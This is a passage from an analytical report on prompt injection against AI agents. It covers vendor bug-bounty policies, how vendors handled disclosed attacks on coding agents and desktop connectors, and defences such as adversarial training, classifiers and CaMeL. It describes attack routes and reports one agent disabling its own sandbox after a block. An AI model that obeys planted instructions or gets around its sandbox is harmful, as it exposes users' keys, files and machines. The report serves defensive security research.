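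This approach is harder to apply to Anthropic's computer-use tool. Developers supply the machine and any confirmation step, so a hijacked agent may never bypass anything Anthropic built. A researcher would have to argue that the model's following the injected instructions was a fault in Anthropic's code, and Anthropic could answer that this was a model response. The tool's beta status on some platforms makes little difference, because Anthropic classes beta products as "non-core" only for the first month after release.

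Anthropic also offers $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. It can therefore reward a researcher for finding a risk customers should know about, but respond with a warning instead of a fix.

Anthropic's main bounty covers faults in its code and excludes jailbreaks. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks "universal" jailbreaks, techniques that let users reliably get a model to break Anthropic's rules whatever the question. Anthropic doesn't name prompt injection by a third party in either programme.

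### A bounty for other companies' products

Researchers whose reports a vendor won't pay for can try 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty programme that pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. It started with jailbreaks in 2024. In March 2026, *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) announced that the programme would also accept attacks on agents.

0DIN bases its bounties on what the attacker can make the application do. Its *Program Scope* lists payments of $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data without authorisation, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands or code. In April 2026 it listed eight applications, mostly coding tools and browsers, including Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser and Antigravity.

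Eddings sets no minimum success rate. 0DIN instead ranks attacks by how much the victim has to do. An attack ranks highest if it needs no action from the victim, lower if it starts when they open a file or visit a page, and lowest if the attacker has to persuade them to take a particular step. 0DIN pays nothing if the victim must paste the attacker's prompt into the agent.

| Programme and date of rules | Injection by a third party | Jailbreaks | Main condition for injections | Highest published award |
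|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Accepted if it causes harm or leaks data | Excluded | Works at least 50% of the time | $7,500 |
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Accepted if it causes a rogue action or data theft | Excluded | Reporter verifies a clear threat | $30,000 |
| Anthropic's bug bounty, May 2026 | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a separate programme for universal jailbreaks | Fault in infrastructure or code | None stated |
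| 0DIN, March and April 2026 | Accepted if it reads or changes data, or runs code | Accepted under separate rules | Victim need not paste in the prompt | $15,000 for agent attacks |

0DIN also pays more for an attack that works on several companies' products. Vendors have the opposite incentive, because they can more easily attribute an attack to the technology, rather than to a fault of their own, when it works on everyone's agents. 0DIN can reward the researcher and publicise the attack, but it relies on the vendor to change the product.

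## What vendors did with individual reports

Researchers who publish an attack on an AI agent usually describe how the vendor responded, and these accounts show how vendors apply their own rules. One hypothesis is that vendors patch ordinary software faults, such as an unchecked input or a gap in a sandbox, but decline reports in which the only fault is that the model obeyed planted text. Ordinary faults have known remedies, whereas vendors tend to describe the model's tendency to obey such text as a limitation of the technology. Many cases fit this hypothesis, but vendors have also declined some reports of ordinary faults and accepted some in which only the model was at fault.

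Most published cases involve coding agents, code editors and desktop connectors, and very few involve agents that work from the screen. The record also leaves out vendors that researchers had no way to contact. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reports.

### One fault, six vendors

The closest thing to a controlled test is *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, in which the cloud security firm Wiz tried the same attack on six coding assistants. The attack relied on a symbolic link, a file that redirects anything written to it to another file. Programmers have known for decades that software should check where such a link leads before writing to it. Wiz disguised a link as a settings file in a project and added setup instructions for the agent to edit it. The agents followed the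 link and changed a file outside the project, such as the one that controls who can log in to the machine remotely.

Amazon fixed the fault 83 days after Wiz reported it, and Google took 85 days. Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, 98 days after the report, and lists the fixed version as 3.0. But Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a test of the later version 3.2.16 on 30 April, so users probably had the fix before 5 June. Amazon and Cursor issued CVEs, and Google was still considering one when Wiz published.

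Augment and Cognition, which makes Windsurf, acknowledged Wiz's report but had not announced a fix by then. Cognition took 113 days to acknowledge it. Their products were among the worst because Augment changed the file without asking the user, and Windsurf changed it before showing the buttons to accept or reject the edit.

Anthropic rejected the report on its coding agent, Claude Code, within a day. It replied that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz objected that the approval dialog named only the disguised link, even though the model's reasoning had identified the real target.

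Claude Code now warns users about such links. Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both companies could be right if the original warning missed some cases. The news site Forkast reports that Claude Code also received a CVE for the fault and a patch in version 2.1.64, but Wiz lists no CVE for Claude Code.

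If Anthropic's dates are right, it had already built a defence against this attack when it declared the attack outside its threat model. These actions are consistent, because a vendor can add a safeguard without promising that it will work, and then need not treat every failure as a vulnerability.

Wiz called Google's response "constructive", but Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, so the praise deserves some caution. Six vendors received reports of the same ordinary fault. Three fixed it, one declined the report and two had not yet acted, which counts against the simple hypothesis.

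### When the model only obeyed

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (February 2026) describes the clearest case in which no component malfunctioned. Claude Desktop Extensions are connectors that let Anthropic's desktop app use other programs, and they run with the user's full privileges. LayerX, a browser security firm, put instructions in a calendar event and asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to another connector, which ran the attacker's code. LayerX blamed Claude's freedom to combine connectors, and acknowledged that a fix would mean restricting the model's autonomy or redesigning how connectors trust one another.

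Anthropic declined to fix this, again because it fell outside the company's threat model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, it described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which connectors to run and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that a victim must have installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised users to take as much care with connectors as with any third-party software.

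LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10, which is reserved for attacks that need no action from the victim, but here the user had asked Claude to act on the calendar. Counting that request as user interaction would lower the score to 9.6 under CVSS 3.1, which is still critical. The figure of 10,000 users is a bigger problem because it counts all active users of the extensions, while the attack needs a particular combination of connectors and, according to Anthropic, permission to run them without asking.

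Anthropic's refusal fits the hypothesis better than the payments that it and two other vendors made for another set of reports. The security engineer Aonan Guan hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub by planting text in the titles, descriptions and comments that the agents read on GitHub. Each agent revealed secret keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid him, but none issued a CVE or published an advisory.

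Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100, and added to the security section of its documentation. Its later bounty rules offer the same sum for a report that leads it to document a risk, so Anthropic may have seen this report mainly as a reason to improve its warning. However, BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a repost of Guan's account, records a fix on 25 November 2025, 39 days after the report.

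GitHub first dismissed the report it received as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report in March 2026, deployed a fix and paid $500, all within 24 days of hearing from Guan. Google paid $1,337, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, though The Next Web says the amount was undisclosed.

These attacks depended on more than the model following injected instructions. The agents also had access to valuable keys and could post them publicly, and a vendor can change either without changing the model. GitHub had tried to do so by filtering the agent's environment, scanning its output for secrets and restricting its network connections. Guan bypassed all three measures, so GitHub had specific defences to repair, which makes this case closer to an ordinary vulnerability than LayerX's attack was.

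Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's email, is a stronger counterexample. The security firm Salt Labs sent it an email with hidden instructions, which Manus recognised as malicious. Salt Labs then disguised the instructions as an unusual form of JavaScript. Manus ran the code in its server environment while trying to decode the message, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported this through Meta's bounty programme and says the flaw is no longer exploitable, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Meta therefore accepted a report in which the agent itself ran code from a stranger's email. It is less clear what Meta changed, and if it only added a filter for this disguise, others could still work.

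### Rehberger's August series

Johann Rehberger, whose 2024 attack on Claude's computer use is the first in this history, published a report on an AI product almost every day in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts but does not give the number of flaws that vendors fixed. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first 15 posts and found that "an alarming number" of the flaws were still unfixed after the 90 or 120 days Rehberger had given vendors to fix them.

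Six of the 29 titles in the two lists mention a fix or a CVE: three on Amp, and one each on Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. This count is a minimum, because other vendors may have fixed flaws without Rehberger saying so in a title.

The model had obeyed planted text in all of these cases, but in most of the six the vendor could block the specific route the attack used without making the model any better at refusing. GitHub Copilot could edit its own settings file and turn on automatic approval for every later command. Claude Code could run certain network lookups without asking, and these could carry stolen data to an attacker. Cursor could leak data through images embedded in diagrams.

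By contrast, Rehberger found that Devin, a coding agent that works largely unattended, had no protection against planted instructions to run commands, and running commands is much of what Devin is for. Willison thought the flaws vendors left unfixed were mostly those whose repair would make the tool dramatically less useful. This explains the LayerX case too, since an assistant that couldn't act on information from a calendar would be a poor assistant. It also suggests that the usefulness lost to a repair matters more to vendors than whether the fault lies in the model or the surrounding software.

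### Ordinary faults that vendors declined

Cost doesn't explain what happened to Mindgard's report on Cursor. On Windows, Cursor looked for the program Git in several places, including the user's open project folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program with the right name there, Cursor ran it without asking and kept running it while the project stayed open. The AI model played no part in the attack, and Mindgard stressed that it involved no prompt injection.

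Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. A month later Cursor's head of security said that an automated step in handling the report had failed, and invited Mindgard to resubmit it through HackerOne, the platform that runs Cursor's bounty programme. HackerOne closed the report the next day as out of scope, but reproduced the flaw and reopened the report after Mindgard objected. Cursor did not respond to repeated requests for an update. Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026, 211 days after its first report.

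Cursor defended the original ruling in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It described a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into their environment. Attacks that depend on malicious material already being there are generally outside the scope of Cursor's bug bounty. Cursor also argued that the risk was narrow because the flaw affected only Windows, and took responsibility for not replying promptly to Mindgard. A spokesperson repeated the shared responsibility argument to the press, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*.

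Cursor pointed customers to Workspace Trust, its version of the trust prompt. But Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* notes that Cursor shipped with this setting off, so a user who opened the project would not have seen the prompt. Mindgard also lists several Git tools whose developers had already fixed the same kind of fault by making the software look for Git only in a trusted location.

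In August 2026 Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor no longer searches the open folder for Git, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The fix was conventional and did not change the AI features. Cursor made it after Mindgard had published the flaw, which suggests that publicity helped, though failures in handling the report may explain some of the delay.

Cursor's stated rule is also a poor guide to its other decisions. Wiz's attack needed a malicious project, yet Cursor fixed it and issued a CVE. In 2025 Check Point Research found that Cursor tied a user's approval of a connector only to the connector's name, so an attacker with access to a shared project could wait for a user to approve a harmless command and then replace it with a dangerous one. This attack also depended on malicious material in the project, but the flaw received a CVE, which Tenable lists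 with a severity of 7.2.

Cursor gave LayerX a similar answer about how it stored secret keys. Paz reported in *CursorJacking* that any extension installed in the editor could read the user's keys and login tokens, because Cursor kept them in an ordinary local database instead of the operating system's protected storage. Again, the attack did not involve tricking a model. Cursor replied that the user decides which extensions to trust, and that a malicious extension could also read other applications' data. As of 28 April 2026, Cursor had not fixed the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

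Forever Security's reports on built-in browsers also involved an ordinary fault. Claude Desktop and VS Code limited a local page to files in its own project folder, but did not apply the limit to background scripts the page could start. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports, citing the trust prompt.

Anthropic's position is less clear than Microsoft's. It declined the report that Forever Security filed on 23 July 2026, but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. Help Net Security does not specify whether the two firms had found the same flaw. If they had, Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about it within a short time, but the decisions may be consistent if Noma had found a different flaw or a way around the trust prompt. Help Net Security names only Codex and VS Code as still vulnerable on 29 October, which implies that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in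 Claude Desktop. OpenAI had not replied to the report on Codex after three months.

### Ordinary faults that vendors fixed

Google's Antigravity fits the hypothesis better. Pillar Security found that one of Antigravity's file-search tools passed text to another program without checking it. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, explains that an attacker could add options that turned a search into code execution. Antigravity treated the search tool as a built-in function and ran it before Secure Mode, Google's strictest setting, could inspect the command, so Secure Mode did not protect users from the attack. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it 53 days later and paid a bounty.

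Planted text started this attack, but Google could repair the search tool without teaching the model to ignore such text. Google also paid $10,000 for a report of another route to code execution in Antigravity. *RCE in Google Antigravity* describes how sudi looked for that route in the local server that carries out the editor's tasks.

Anthropic made a similar fix to Claude's Chrome extension, which acts inside a user's browser and so is closer to a computer-use agent than most products in this record. The extension trusted every site under Anthropic's claude.ai address, including one where attackers could run their own code. Koi Security found that an attacker could use this to send Claude instructions when the victim merely visited a page. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* reports that Anthropic patched the extension in version 1.0.41.

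Cursor's patch of 1 October 2026 is a mixed case because the agent both followed an injected command and disabled its sandbox, and the second step gave Cursor something specific to fix. A web page in the editor's built-in browser showed a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user could approve it by just pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, so the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to. Cursor fixed the flaw 21 days after Forever Security reported it, but never replied to the researchers.

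| Report and product | Type of product | Fault | Vendor's response | Time from report | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX on Claude Desktop Extensions | Desktop connectors | Model passed calendar text to a tool that runs code | Declined as outside the threat model | Unfixed at publication, February 2026 | None reported |
| Guan on Anthropic, Google and GitHub | Coding agents | Model obeyed comments and revealed keys | All three paid | 24 to 83 days to payment | None |
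| Salt Labs on Manus | General agent with email access | Agent ran code hidden in an email | Fixed | Not published | None reported |
| Wiz on Amazon Q, Antigravity and Cursor | Coding assistants | Followed links out of the project | Fixed | 83, 85 and at most 98 days | Amazon and Cursor; Google considering |
| Wiz on Claude Code | Coding agent | Same | Declined as outside the threat model; now warns users | Declined in one day | Accounts differ |
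| Wiz on Augment and Windsurf | Coding assistants | Same | Acknowledged | No fix announced by July 2026 | None listed |
| Mindgard on Cursor | Code editor | Ran a program from the project folder | Out of bounty scope, later fixed | Over seven months | Issued by a third party |
| Paz on Cursor | Code editor | Stored keys without protection | Declined as the user's trust decision | Unfixed on 28 April 2026 | None reported |
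| Forever Security on VS Code | Browser in a code editor | File limit missed background scripts | Declined, citing the trust prompt | Unfixed on 29 October 2026 | None reported |
| Forever Security on Cursor | Browser in a code editor | Agent obeyed a page and disabled its sandbox | Fixed without a reply | 21 days | None reported |
| Pillar Security on Antigravity | Coding agent | Search tool did not check its input | Fixed and paid | 53 days | None reported |

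### What predicts the outcome

The hypothesis is about half right. Vendors usually fix ordinary software faults eventually, but they sometimes decline the report first. They also sometimes accept reports of attacks that work mainly because the model follows injected instructions.

For Anthropic, the trust prompt seems to be a better predictor of whether a report leads to a fix. Anthropic rejected reports from Wiz and Forever Security because the user had already trusted the folder. But it patched a flaw that bypassed the trust prompt, and that flaw received a CVE. According to a post that Intruder reproduces, a project could change Claude Code's settings before the prompt appeared, so that the user never saw it. Guan's attack on Anthropic's code reviewer also came from a stranger's contribution, not from a folder that its owner had chosen to trust. Anthropic's decisions are more consistent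 than they first appear, although Noma's report may be an exception.

Google likewise fixed an attack that defeated Secure Mode, a protection it had explicitly offered. Cursor's decisions are harder to predict. It declined to treat the Git flaw as a vulnerability, even though by default Cursor never asked the user to trust the project.

Vendors decide separately how to handle a report and whether to change the product. Cursor ruled Mindgard's report out of scope and later changed the code. Claude Code warns about the links in Wiz's attack, and Claude Desktop no longer appears among the products with an open browser flaw. Counting these three cases as permanently accepted risks would overstate how much vendors leave unfixed. However, none of the researchers received a commitment that the vendor would fix the next flaw of the same kind.

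Most of the evidence comes from LayerX, Mindgard, Pillar, Salt and Wiz, which all sell security products. These firms benefit when a flaw looks severe and a vendor looks negligent. Wiz followed its findings with a description of how its own sensor detects the attack. LayerX chose its own severity scores, the 10 for Claude's connectors and an 8.2 for Cursor's key storage.

People without that incentive have backed some of the findings. HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's attack, and Anthropic rated Guan's above 9. Guan worked with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, and Willison describes Rehberger as independent. Vendors also gave mixed responses to Guan's and Rehberger's reports, so marketing alone doesn't explain the pattern.

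### What users lose without a CVE

Once the Cursor flaw had a CVE, companies could learn of it from several sources besides Mindgard's blog. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, issued the CVE on 17 July 2026, three days after Mindgard went public. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) scored the flaw 8.7 and 8.8 under two versions of CVSS. Within an hour, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had added its own assessment to the record, noting that a demonstration of the attack existed. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw the same day in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), and the security firm Rapid7 added it to its database.

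Users of the agents that Guan attacked had no such help. The Next Web points out that scanners don't flag a flaw without a CVE, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. This matters most to customers who stay on one version of a tool so that an update can't break their work. They may keep running a vulnerable version because nobody has given them a reason to change it. Automatic updates reduce the problem, and Amazon told most of its customers that they didn't need to do anything about the flaw Wiz found. But a security team may still want to know whether an attacker could have got in before the update.

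A third-party CVE only partly replaces a vendor advisory. VulnCheck's record, last updated on 28 July, lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and gives no fixed version. A scanner that checked only for that version would miss other vulnerable releases. Customers had to look elsewhere to learn that Cursor had changed the code, and one asked on the company's forum for an official notice. In the thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, Cursor confirmed the change, called the criticism of its communication fair and promised to improve.

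Vendors rarely issue CVEs for prompt injection, for two practical reasons. When a vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model for everyone at once, so customers have no version to update. And if the change makes an attack less likely but still possible, the vendor has no safe version to name. Neither reason applies well to the tools Guan attacked, which customers ran inside their own GitHub projects and could keep on an old version.

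Vendors can also issue CVEs for attacks that begin with planted text. In 2025, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code both received CVEs for flaws in Rehberger's series, but these covered Copilot's ability to rewrite its own settings and Claude Code's list of pre-approved commands, both of which the vendor could change. The hypothesis holds better for CVEs than for repairs. In the cases here, every known CVE is for an ordinary software fault, and the reports that depend mainly on the model following planted instructions have none, even when the vendor paid for them.

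## Whether prompt injection can be fixed

If models obey planted text because of a limitation of the technology, a vendor that issued a CVE and a "fixed" version would be promising something it couldn't deliver, and it would be more honest to issue a warning instead.

Fixing prompt injection could mean eliminating it as a class, blocking particular attacks, or containing the harm when an attack succeeds. There is good evidence that nobody can eliminate the class with current models without giving up much of what makes the agents useful. But vendors do block particular attacks, and they can contain much of the harm with ordinary security engineering.

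### Why SQL injection has a remedy

The clearest version of the argument is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A website might build a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a name, into a line of SQL. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database can't distinguish that addition from the developer's command, so it runs both.

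The remedy is the parameterised query. The website sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value to look up. If an attacker types an entire command, the database searches for a customer whose name is that text. This works even against new wording because it doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder, because it receives its instructions and the web page as one sequence of tokens, the small units that make up its input. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends, but the marks are part of the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to respect them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of defence on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. An attack that imitated the model's own chat formatting succeeded in 45.7% of tests with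 the marks and 46.2% without them.

David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer or less harmful. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

OpenAI started from a similar premise two weeks later but drew a different conclusion. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on web pages for the user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI took this as a reason to keep finding and patching attacks, not to withhold the product.

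Neither document proves that prompt injection cannot be fixed. David C writes of "current" models and says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the flaw. The argument shows that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data, but not that the failure rate must stay high. People have no separate channel for instructions either, and OpenAI wants users eventually to trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague. One difference from people is that an attacker who fools one copy of a model can try the same trick on every other copy.

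### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trained an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Before revising an injection, the attacker could test it in a simulator and read the target agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all users.

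Training of this kind works best against attacks that resemble those in the training set. He et al. ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B and retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks, about twice as many as RL-Hammer. Yet the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was more vulnerable afterwards. The most effective of three new attacks succeeded against it on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the test had only 40 tasks, with 19 successful attacks against 11, although the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons.

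He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reword that trick rather than try a new one. A vendor can therefore train a model on thousands of successful attacks and fix only a few weaknesses.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It then trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. On average, fewer than 0.5% of pre-written attacks worked against the two small models it hardened for this test. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts per task succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The 10% was on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions by their source. Before PIPETTE's training, the same attack had succeeded on 92.5%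 of the tasks despite OpenAI's training.

The hardened agents remained useful. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 tasks after training, up from 60. But these were small open models that called structured tools, and the attackers used a 4-billion-parameter model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Checking each planned action would also be harder on a screen, because the purpose of "click at this pixel" is less clear than that of "send this file to Alice".

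In the large public competition described earlier, 3.1% of attacks on computer-use agents succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most and least resistant models were both easier to hijack through a screen than through structured tools. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, succeeded 1.1% of the time through a screen and 0.6% through tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, the rates were 16.2% and 8.9%.

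The competition also supports the claim that the weakness is general. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

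### Scanning for injections

An injection classifier can catch attacks that the main model would follow. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts at each of its browser test environments. Its older safeguards reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%.

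A classifier has the same basic problem as the model, because it also has to judge text by its content. David C warns especially against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them in infinitely many ways. In He and colleagues' tests, the PromptGuard classifier let through 0.2% of the attacks that imitated chat formatting, but 31% of those that referred to the agent's own tools.

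Classifiers can also stop the user's task along with the attack. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Under the chat-formatting attack, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished 16% of users' tasks, compared with 58% for the agent that PIPETTE trained. For a computer-use agent, the flagged item may be a screenshot that also shows the button it has to press next. Anthropic avoids this by having Claude check the suspicious instruction, but that leaves the decision to the model the attacker is trying to fool.

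### What the measured rates mean

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts attackers were given, which varies widely between tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results against especially strong attacks. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card.

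| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent working from the screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% (57.1% at 200 with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Agent working from the screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 1 scenario (7.1%), with or without classifiers | Anthropic |
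| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-OSS-20B after PIPETTE | Structured tools, 40 tasks | Up to 248 | 10% | He and colleagues |

The measured success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time in the public competition and 1.4% of the time in Anthropic's browser test with improved safeguards, but an attacker given 100 tries with strong attacks succeeded 63% of the time. These figures can all be correct because the first two count individual attempts, including many poor ones, while the last counts how often an attacker eventually gets through.

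Models have still improved quickly. The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% for Opus 4.6 correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If Anthropic used the same 14 scenarios throughout, the number in which an attacker succeeded without classifiers in place fell in about six months from 11 with Opus 4.6 to 7 with Opus 4.8 and 1 with Opus 5.

Opus 5 is more vulnerable in the remaining scenario than the average suggests. All the successful attacks behind Anthropic's overall rate of 0.54% came from that scenario, so the attacker succeeded there about 15 times in 200, or about once in every 13 attempts. The classifiers reduced this to about seven in 200, so an attacker who found this weakness would still not need many attempts.

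The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The test used Anthropic's own software, which has other safeguards around the model. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have easily beaten defences that once had a reported attack success rate of zero. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Claude Code that recorded a rate of 0.00%, after which Johann Rehberger reported rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample.

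Differences between vendors weaken the argument that prompt injection can't be fixed more than any single low score does. After 15 attempts, attackers were ten times as likely to have hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison and benefits from it, but Gray Swan, an outside firm, built the test. If the gap is real, OpenAI can't attribute most of its model's failures to a limit of the technology, because a competitor using the same kind of technology has avoided them.

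### Asking the user first

A confirmation request can stop a hijacked agent just before it does damage. Atlas asks before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This works only if the system recognises that an action is consequential and the user notices that it is wrong.

A program can require approval for every call to a "send email" tool. When an agent clicks through a screen instead, the program can't as easily identify which clicks send an email. The model therefore often has to decide when to request approval, and it may already be following the attacker's instructions.

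An attacker can also choose an action that looks like part of the task. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the user asked for urgent emails, and the injection told the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all of their scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide the attack. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude's computer-use tool with its classifiers on. Opus 5 resisted them all, but Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to someone impersonating the user's colleague. A user who expected the agent to send that report could easily approve the request without noticing the address.

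Asking users to confirm actions more often doesn't solve this, because people who see many security prompts start approving them without reading them. Confirmation works best for a few rare actions that software can identify without relying on the model.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Running the agent in a virtual machine or on a restricted network limits what an attacker gains by hijacking it, but doesn't make it harder to hijack. These controls don't have to recognise hostile text, so rewording an attack doesn't defeat them. A flaw in the virtual machine could still defeat it, but that would be an ordinary bug, which vendors know how to fix.

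David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. He credits this rule to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't give a random person who emails it access to its internal tools, so a model reading that person's message shouldn't have access to them either.

An agent that calls structured tools can follow this rule by reading email in a separate step, without access to its tools. A computer-use agent sees strangers' text on many screens, often next to the controls it needs. If the rule were applied strictly, the agent would have only a stranger's privileges most of the time. OpenAI offers something close to this in Atlas's logged-out mode, which it recommends for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. For tasks that do need them, the user has to give the agent the access an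 attacker would want.

### Making the plan before reading the page

The most restrictive designs separate the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has a planner that sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model reads the emails and pages and returns values that the program needs, such as a date, but it can't use any tools. Planted text may corrupt one of those values, but it can't add a step, because the program was complete before the second model read the text.

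With structured tools, the CaMeL defense reduces task completion fairly little. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, CaMeL let through 1.7% of pre-written attacks, compared with 33% for the unprotected agent. When there was no attack, it completed 57.7% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the unprotected agent.

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each click, but a planner that never sees the screen can't. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write branches for everything it might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for tasks with structured tools.

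The protected agent retained up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. This figure counts a task as complete if any of five tries succeeded. On the first try, the protected agent completed 28% of the tasks.

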